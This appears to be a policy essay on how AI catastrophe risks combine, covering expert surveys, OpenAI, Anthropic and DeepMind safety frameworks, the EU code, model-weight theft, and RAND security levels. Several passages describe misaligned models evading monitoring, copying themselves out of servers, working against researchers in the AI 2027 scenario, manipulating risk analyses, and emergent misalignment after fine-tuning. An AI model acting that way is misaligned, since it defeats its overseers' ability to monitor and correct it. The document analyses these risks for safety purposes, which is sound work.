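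The problem has partial solutions. Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* restates it for a machine with two ways of failing, and builds on earlier work showing that the data still put upper and lower bounds on each failure's own distribution. Heckman and Honoré's *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which additional information about each case overturns the negative result. For AI, this might mean comparing companies that differ in, for example, how much they spend on security. Such a study would need many companies and many failures, and hopefully there will never be enough catastrophes to supply the data.

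Smaller incidents are more promising as evidence. A breach that does limited damage leaves the company, its models and its rivals in place, so people can see whether a second incident follows. Tsiatis's result doesn't apply there, because both events can be observed. The evidence is still hard to interpret, since a company that reacts sensibly to the first incident also changes the odds of the next.

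### Toby Ord on adding up existential risks

The best-known estimate of total risk is in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. He estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He gives 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each to engineered pandemics and to unforeseen dangers from human activity, 1 in 50 to other human-made dangers, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Natural dangers such as asteroids add very little. He puts the total at about 1 in 6, and says that his numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude.

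Adding up his separate estimates gives about 19%, and treating the risks as independent gives about 18%. His own total of 1 in 6 is just under 17%. It may be slightly lower because the dangers tend to occur in the same possible futures, such as those in which countries fail to cooperate, though rounding could also explain so small a difference.

Ord also points out that the value of removing one risk depends on the others. Suppose two independent risks of 90% and 10% together leave a 9% chance of survival. Removing the smaller raises that to 10%, while removing the larger raises it to 90%. The larger risk is nine times as big, but removing it does 81 times as much good. Ord notes that this effect almost disappears when all the risks are close to zero. For the imaginary AI company, removing the 0.6% risk would lower the total by 0.59 percentage points if the risks are independent, which is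 nearly the full 0.6. Correlation can still change the company's priorities. If every misuse catastrophe would come in a year that also had a structural one, eliminating misuse would not change the chance of at least one catastrophe.

To account for triggering, Ord borrows the term "risk factor" from public health. Smoking, for example, makes several causes of death more likely, though death certificates don't list it as one. War between great powers might likewise raise existential risk by speeding up weapons programmes and ending cooperation on everything else. Ord suggests measuring a risk factor by how much of the total risk would disappear without it. For great-power war he guesses about a tenth, or more than one percentage point over the century, which is far more than he gives to climate change.

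A risk factor's contribution is already included in the other risks, so adding it as a separate risk would count the same catastrophes twice.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides separate numbers for many AI risks. The numbers come from a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then change their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

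The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only those they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low, less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina by the comparison in Carlsmith's report.

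The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power and 16.6% for competition between developers or states. If the world took practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts still put five risks above 10% (including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality) and none below 5%.

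Saeri and colleagues warn readers in a footnote against concluding that at least one catastrophe is very likely, because their survey didn't assess the joint probability of the outcomes, which are probably correlated.

The warning matters because the possible range is wide. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the combined risk could be as low as 21.5%, the largest single figure in the survey. The upper and lower bounds are nearly 80 percentage points apart for this survey, compared with less than one for the imaginary company, because the survey's separate risks are much larger.

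The 85% is probably too high. Some of the categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competition between developers is also largely a risk factor in Ord's sense. The survey describes it as raising the chance that companies release unsafe systems, and the harm from those systems would then appear under other headings as well.

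Averaging the experts' answers before combining the risks can also overstate the total, because the panel disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes are. Suppose half of the experts put each of the 18 risks at 20% and the other half put each at zero. The average is 10% for every risk, and combining those averages as if the risks were independent gives a total of 85%. But if each expert's total is calculated first, the pessimists get 98% and the optimists get zero, which averages to 49%. The results differ because the pessimists are either right or wrong about AI in general, which links all 18 risks even if the catastrophes themselves would be unrelated.

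The separate figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, some of them self-nominated. They also acknowledge that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse catastrophes (one required 800 million deaths).

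A future survey could estimate the combined risk by asking each expert for the chance that none of the catastrophes happens. To learn whether one disaster could trigger another, it could ask experts to estimate the same risk twice, first assuming that another disaster has happened and then assuming that it hasn't. Saeri and colleagues do describe one common cause, competition, in words. Their experts gave most of the responsibility for preventing harm to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments. Competition can put cautious developers at a disadvantage and also lead developers to press governments for weaker rules, so both main safeguards could weaken at the same time.

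## How company safety frameworks and the EU code set thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly set a separate limit for each danger. They publish these limits in safety frameworks, which are policies for keeping their models' risks acceptable. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. Twelve developers now have one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

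### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks are an example of a per-risk threshold. The company starts with a danger, that its models will help people carry out large and sophisticated attacks, and then describes levels of ability that would make the danger worse. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the highest of three cyber tiers is for a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches this tier if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target.

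Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that measure its abilities indirectly. Low scores on some of these tests can help rule out that the model has reached a tier, but high scores don't prove that it has. OpenAI therefore also considers attempts by human experts to make the model do harm, and sometimes tests by outside groups. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as having reached it. OpenAI then decides whether its safeguards are strong enough for that level of risk. If they aren't, it won't deploy the model until it has added more.

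OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is also organized by category of danger, and its top level is "Critical". OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework the foundation of its approach, although Axios reported in August that the company was going to rewrite its safety rules. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

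That decision concerned one danger, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, though OpenAI is still working out how to assess manipulation. When OpenAI decides whether to accept the remaining risk, it reviews the tiers for each category and allows a safety margin. It never combines the categories, and it has no rule for how a high tier in one should affect another. The framework calls for a "holistic judgment" only when deciding whether a model has reached a particular threshold.

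A model like Astra makes this a practical problem, because hacking ability is useful to an escaping model as well as to a criminal. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control depend on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive people and evade monitoring. If two misaligned models are equal in those respects but only one can break into well-defended systems, that one has more ways out of the company's servers. A Critical finding in cyber should therefore raise the estimate of loss-of-control risk too. OpenAI's rules allow this adjustment but don't require it.

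OpenAI also measures severe harm one incident at a time, and its numerical test is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Ten attacks costing $200 million each would do $2 billion in damage, but none would meet the test.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets four thresholds. They are shown here in shortened form, beside the ratings Anthropic gave under an earlier version of the policy in its February *Risk Report* (2026).

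| Danger | Threshold | Rating of the risk in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to get and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
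| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A model has enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress | Very low |

Each threshold has its own safeguards. To protect against known weapons, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), vets the users it exempts from them, pays outsiders to find ways around them, and secures the model weights. To protect against sabotage, it monitors what models do inside the company and tests whether they are inclined to deceive people. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had passed the threshold for known weapons (CB-1) but not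 the one for novel weapons (CB-2), and rated its misalignment risk "low".

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which must assess each threat, give an overall risk assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's policy describes the overall assessment in one sentence and gives no method for it. In the overall assessment section of the February report, Anthropic concludes that risks are low "for each of our priority threat models", which repeats the four separate judgements without combining them.

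Omitting a combined total matters little when every risk is tiny, since four risks of one in 10,000 can't add up to more than four in 10,000. It matters more if the ratings rise together. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" in that month's report. Anthropic also revised its past assessment of the risk from known weapons upward, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. It kept automated research at "low", but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for the models. No rating was above "low", but readers can't add up ratings expressed in words, so they couldn't tell how much the total risk had grown.

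Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the same commentary describes cyber ability as the biggest driver of change in the August report. Anthropic and OpenAI divide the dangers differently, but the ability to hack is relevant to more than one danger in each company's framework.

Anthropic recognises some interactions between risks in its documents. It singles out AI research because automating it could make all the other threats "develop very quickly". It also prioritises sabotage that would raise the chance of another catastrophe by half or more, reasoning that the expected harm from such sabotage would be about half the harm from the catastrophe. That makes sabotage largely a risk factor in Toby Ord's sense. Anyone adding up Anthropic's risks would first have to check whether the other ratings already include catastrophes that sabotage made possible.

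The February report also discusses an effect that the four ratings don't cover. Anthropic's models may help rivals build powerful systems sooner, for example through distillation (training a model on another's outputs), and those rivals may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic adds in a footnote that faster progress may leave less time for research on systems that are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet so dangerous. A developer could in this way shorten the safe period even if none of its own models passed a threshold. The footnote also lists ways acceleration might reduce risk, such as preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and Anthropic doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

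Anthropic does consider total risk across developers. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version required a pause if the company couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The argument may well be right, but it uses total risk across developers as a reason to continue past a limit, whereas adding up the dangers from a single company's models would usually be a reason to stop earlier.

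### Google DeepMind's merged category

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, is also based on capability levels. The company tests whether a model has reached one and prepares safeguards in advance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomes the new version's stronger security requirements against misuse, which include protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The reviewer finds the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

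The new version also merges misalignment and machine-learning research into one category. The two are closely linked because a misaligned model that does AI research could sabotage the training of its successors. Merging categories is one way to account for such an interaction, but it would be hard to do for every pair of risks, and a single category covering all of them would amount to a judgement on total risk.

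### What the EU code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a judgement on total risk. Developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. The Code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models.

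Measure 4.1 requires a developer to define tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For some less central risks, a developer may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must then describe how it will use these criteria to decide whether each risk "and the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and explain why its method ensures that both are.

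Under Measure 4.2, the developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

The Code therefore requires developers to apply their criteria to each risk, with a safety margin, and to use the results to judge the total as well. Measure 4.1 has no formula for getting from the separate judgements to the overall one. A company could comply by setting its separate limits low enough for their sum to be acceptable. It might also claim that the total must be acceptable because each part is. That would be a poor justification, since three risks below 1% came to 1.49% in the earlier example. But the Code doesn't say how much total risk is too much, so an official who objected would have no figure to cite.

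Checking the sum is even harder because the Code lets developers estimate risks in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The safety margin might help. It has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and people getting around safeguards. A careful company could widen the margin to cover the effects of one risk on another, although the measure doesn't list these among the uncertainties.

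Other parts of the Code do address interactions. It defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might create one "alone or in combination with other factors", and acknowledges that some types of risk overlap. When developers identify risks, they should consider whether one can set off others. But they analyse each identified risk separately and must write scenarios for each one. Measure 2.2 doesn't specifically ask for a scenario that runs from a stolen model to a cyberattack to an international crisis, though a developer may write one, and the requirement for "appropriate" scenarios may even imply that it should.

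The Code's rules on serious incidents may be more useful for studying interactions between risks. Developers have to report the chain of events, the root causes and any patterns in near misses that seem connected. With enough reports, researchers could begin to see whether one kind of failure makes another more likely, which they can't learn from a first catastrophe.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also the public summary of the framework OpenAI wrote to meet the Code. The summary contains no judgement on overall risk. The full version, which signatories must share with the EU's AI Office, may contain one.

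### Twelve frameworks and their missing tolerances

A company can't limit its total risk without deciding how much risk it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many of the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

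The criteria come from Campos and colleagues (2025), who adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their scheme, a company first states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses pairs of measurements, one for the danger and one for the safeguards. For example, if a model solves more than a set fraction of laboratory problems, its filters must block at least a set fraction of misuse attempts. The company has to show that each pair of thresholds keeps the remaining risk below the stated maximum. If it can't make the safeguards good enough, it should pause.

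Most of the frameworks don't state a risk tolerance. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company that names safeguards without naming a tolerance has still accepted some level of risk, but outsiders can't see what it is. This also makes it hard to notice when the company becomes more permissive. The kind of tolerance Campos and colleagues recommend could apply to one danger or to all of them together. Either way, the company would have to produce risk figures that someone could add up.

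Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and some of the scoring was subjective, so the scores shouldn't be read as measures of safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their frameworks.

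Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has identified yet. A limit on total risk should leave some room for such dangers, as Ord's estimate did.

### Reasons to keep the thresholds separate

An advantage of separate thresholds is that they turn a vague worry into a testable question. For example, experts can design a test of whether a model helps a student make a known pathogen, and other experts can criticise the test. Total risk can't be tested this way. It can only be calculated, and most of the inputs are guesses.

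Outsiders can also check a narrow claim. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automated research, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR had several significant objections to the analysis and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. A single figure that combined four dangers would have been much harder to review.

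Different dangers also need different safeguards. Anthropic notes that its automated systems for detecting bioweapons work aren't designed to catch sabotage by a model. If a company learned only that its total risk was too high, it wouldn't know whether to improve its filters, its monitoring or its security.

Separate limits also make it clear who has to act. A team responsible for biological risk knows that it must act when a model passes the biological threshold. If only the total were limited, that team could wait for the security team to reduce the risk it handles instead. Anthropic says it focuses on a few threats partly because it expects to develop better safeguards that way than by spreading its staff across a much longer list. It also says that safeguards built for one threat often help with others.

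A limit on total risk can be too permissive. A company whose only limit was a total risk of 3% could run a 2.9% risk of a pandemic as long as its other risks were very small. It could also make its models harder to steal and then weaken its biological safeguards while staying within the limit.

These are good reasons to keep separate thresholds for choosing tests and safeguards. But they don't show that separate thresholds are enough, because a company could keep all of them and also check the combined risk.

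### A budget for total risk

The easiest way to add that check is to divide a total among the separate limits. If a company wants the chance of any catastrophe to stay below B and gives danger i a limit of Lᵢ, it needs

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ ≤ B

The earlier example of three limits of a third of a percent each followed this rule. The rule works however the dangers are related, as long as the estimate for each danger includes catastrophes set off by the other dangers. The company keeps its separate teams and tests and changes only where it sets the limits.

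As in that example, a single risk could then force the company to stop while the total was still acceptable. The company could avoid this by letting one team use an allowance that another doesn't need, but somebody would have to approve the transfer and cancel it if risk rose for the team that gave it up. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could do this, since they already make the final decision on risk assessments.

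The larger difficulty is that most thresholds describe what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. To add risks together, a company would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe once a model can, for example, replace a rare weapons expert and safeguards are in place. It would also need a single definition of catastrophe. OpenAI's test starts at 50 deaths from one incident, while Anthropic's policy is about harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Adding a 1% chance of the first kind of harm to a 1% chance of the second would give a number with no clear meaning.

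Expected damage, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, avoids this problem because the expected damages of several dangers add up exactly even when the dangers are correlated. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this kind to decide which threats to prioritize. But a 0.1% chance of a million deaths and a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, and a company trying to prevent the collapse of a society would not treat them as equal. Separate risk budgets for different sizes of disaster would preserve that distinction.

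### Scenarios and safety cases

Companies could also look for interactions by writing scenarios in which one danger affects another. For example, the cyber team might describe a major attack carried out with the company's model, and every other team would then re-estimate its own risk assuming the attack had happened. This would expose the mistake in the earlier example, where an assessor gave a 2% chance of a crisis because he assumed a year without an attack.

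Four dangers have 12 possible links of this kind, since a cyberattack that leads to a loss of control is different from a loss of control that leads to a cyberattack. A company could manage that many, but the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues have 552, so it would have to choose the likeliest. It would probably miss some, so it could use scenarios to show that a total is too low, but not that it is high enough.

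A safety case can bring all of this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, AI developers usually argue that a model isn't able to do the harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Anthropic has moved in this direction. It used to list fixed AI Safety Levels, but its current policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, because the company can't yet specify which tests and safeguards will be needed.

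The recommendation for automated research comes closest to a combined case. Under it, a developer whose models reach that threshold should argue that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, and no malicious insider will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. This puts misuse and misalignment in the same argument, so a reader can look for safeguards that several parts of it rely on.

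Arguments are harder to check than test scores. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument, and thinks third parties should eventually decide. For now, its policy requires a full outside review if a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body, can also request a review of all or part of any report.

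The evidence may also depend on the models it describes. Anthropic warns that by the time AI automates research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and could manipulate that analysis. In February 2026, Claude models were already running and scoring parts of Anthropic's alignment tests. One version of Claude reviewed proposed code changes and watched for misbehaviour by other copies, and another filtered and summarised the warnings. Anthropic trusts the models that carry out its tests mainly on the basis of dozens of hours of human checking. If those models shared an unnoticed flaw, the company could be wrong about several dangers at once, and comparing its ratings of those dangers would not reveal the mistake.

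## Stolen and copied models

Stealing a model doesn't change what it can do, so it doesn't take the model past the capability thresholds in company frameworks. But the stolen copy no longer has the safeguards that made its abilities acceptable.

### What changes when someone steals a model

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at hacking and sometimes deceives its testers. The company uses it only for internal research. A few employees have access, other programs monitor everything it does, and the company can switch it off. The company worries mainly about misalignment, because outsiders can't get access to the model to misuse it.

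A thief who copies the model's weights gets its hacking ability without the monitoring, the access limits or the off switch, so the model becomes a misuse danger as well. Whatever makes the model deceive its testers is also in the weights, so the thief inherits that problem, perhaps without knowing it.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief needs besides the weights: the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't repair or recall the copy.

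How much misuse follows a theft depends on the thief. A government that steals a model to get ahead of its rivals has good reason to guard it closely. A criminal who posts the weights online makes them available to every other criminal, and this can't be undone. A team that estimates misuse risk by assuming the model will stay on the company's servers leaves out both cases. This is the same mistake as estimating the chance of an international crisis in a given year by assuming there will be no cyberattacks.

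The claim that a thief would test the model less carefully than its developer is only an assumption. A thief is probably in a hurry and lacks the developer's training records and test results. But a spy agency has reason to distrust software it took from an enemy, and with the weights it can study the model as closely as it likes.

### Retraining a model to do harm

Someone who steals a model to attack people would probably retrain it for that purpose. Experiments on "emergent misalignment" suggest that the retraining could also change the model in ways the thief doesn't want.

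In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and an assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including a claim that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

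Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the result. Plausibly, the model learned to behave like an assistant that would secretly sabotage a stranger's program, and such an assistant would have other bad traits too.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

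If the same thing happens with stolen models, misuse can cause misalignment. For example, a gang that trains a stolen model to trick victims might find that it also tricks the gang.

But this may not happen to every thief. Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained simply to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often than the model trained on insecure code, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions. So a thief can probably weaken a model's refusals without making it hostile in general. An army training a model for openly military hacking may also be doing something more like training it to write insecure code for a security class than training it to be a dishonest assistant. And giving an alarming answer to a question about ruling the world is very different from planning to do it.

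The damage may also be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's good behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples. The danger therefore comes mostly from thieves who don't test the model, since those who do could fix it.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) traces the effects of a model theft on safety work. The scenario describes a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

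By early 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2 that triples the speed of its research on AI algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection, though the team can't tell whether it would try to. OpenBrain decides not to release it. In February, Chinese spies use an insider's login to copy Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. A monitoring program detects an unusual transfer, but too late to stop the theft.

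The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The theft therefore causes an international crisis before anyone has used Agent-2 to hurt people.

A later model in the scenario, Agent-3-mini, illustrates the risk of misuse more clearly. Its safeguards are very hard to get around while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. But an outside evaluator who retrains it on public bioweapons data finds that it can then guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. The government believes terrorists with the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

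The theft of Agent-2 affects safety work most in September, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them. They want to stop using it and go back to an older model. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and they worry that a pause would give China the lead because DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, opponents of a pause make the same argument to a committee of company and government officials.

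*AI 2027* describes Agent-2, the stolen model, as mostly aligned. In the story, its misalignment matters much less than the pressure its theft puts on OpenBrain to keep using a far more dangerous model.

This chain assumes several things, including that China succeeds in stealing Agent-2 and that DeepCent has enough computing power to benefit. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it started too late and infiltrated the wrong places. In August, DeepCent is still moving at only half OpenBrain's pace, mostly because it has fewer chips.

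AI 2027 also doesn't describe what would have happened without the theft. DeepCent was about six months behind in mid-2026. With fewer chips and weaker AI researchers, it would probably have fallen further back, so the theft probably explains much of why the gap narrowed. It is less clear whether OpenBrain would have paused with a year's lead. Its leaders had other reasons not to, including the weak evidence and the money they could make.

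OpenBrain's two-month lead in August 2027 is also a larger gap in technology than a six-month lead in early 2026. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead equals about nine months of progress at the human pace. By August 2027, AI makes DeepCent's research 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. If OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 over the previous two months, its lead equals between 20 and 50 months of progress at the human pace. If OpenBrain stopped, a company with a multiplier of 10 that was otherwise as fast as OpenBrain would need two to five months to catch up.

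How much a two-month pause helps safety depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research. If AI speeds it up as much as it does work on algorithms, researchers could do years' worth of work in those two months, but they would do little more than the usual two months' worth if people still had to check most of the results by hand.

Security measures can also hinder safety work. In May, three months after the theft, the government requires clearances for OpenBrain's staff, and some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs or influence because officials fear they will leak information.

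The authors have since revised their forecasts of how fast AI will progress. In July 2025 they made their median date for an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast. Slower progress would give companies more time to improve their security, but we can't infer from it whether a theft would succeed. China also steals Agent-2 in a related scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, but this repeats the assumption and isn't further evidence for it.

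### How hard the weights are to steal

RAND defines five security levels, according to the attackers that each one should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, restricted access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
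| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying the weights harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain reaches SL3 before the theft. That is good protection against criminals, but its thief is a government.

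RAND found 38 ways to attack a model's weights, from stolen passwords to military takeover. Many are independent, so spending more to block one doesn't make up for leaving another open. A company with excellent network security can still lose its model to an employee who takes a bribe. But along any one route, the thief may have to get through several layers of security. These layers help much less if they share a weakness, because a thief who can exploit it in one layer can exploit it in the others.

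In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it. The experts it interviewed disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a standard for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Their task force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The first draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

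That may be too late, because a company could have a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal before it has a building that can protect it. The standard is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and it cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028.

The draft also covers misaligned models that try to copy themselves out, which it treats as an insider threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against such models overlap substantially with defences against foreign spies, though this version has no measures specifically for misaligned AI. Their most important shared defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave the area where the weights are. The stolen model in *AI 2027* takes up about three terabytes. It could leave in half a minute through a data centre's full outbound connection of 100 gigabytes a second, but a spy or the model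 itself would need about five weeks to send it through a link limited to one megabyte a second.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that a limit like this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts debated whether limiting output would seriously interfere with legitimate work.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the ideas behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better. Some of these can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so RAND considers them harder to protect than weights. A rival that learns them would still have to train its own model, but the original developer's lead would shrink. The main remedy is to limit how many people know a complete technique. At the highest levels, this could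 mean restricting staff travel and remote work.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. By 2024, RAND had counted one leak of a leading model and arguably a second, citing news reports about Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral. Neither case resembles a secret operation by a foreign government. The short public record is only partly reassuring, because the most capable attackers often remain undiscovered for years and governments rarely publicise what they find. However, the lack of known cases isn't evidence that secret thefts have happened.

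### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without needing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It is controversial when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission.

In April 2026, the White House accused foreign actors of doing this on an "industrial scale". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), presidential adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic had accused several Chinese companies of the same thing earlier that year.

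WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published on 8 September. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports the agencies' claim that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, saying the figure leaves out the real cost of the data it got through distillation.

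In February 2026, Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies allegedly hide their locations by going through resellers and spread their requests over large pools of accounts. The average was roughly 670 exchanges per account, which could easily look like an ordinary customer's use.

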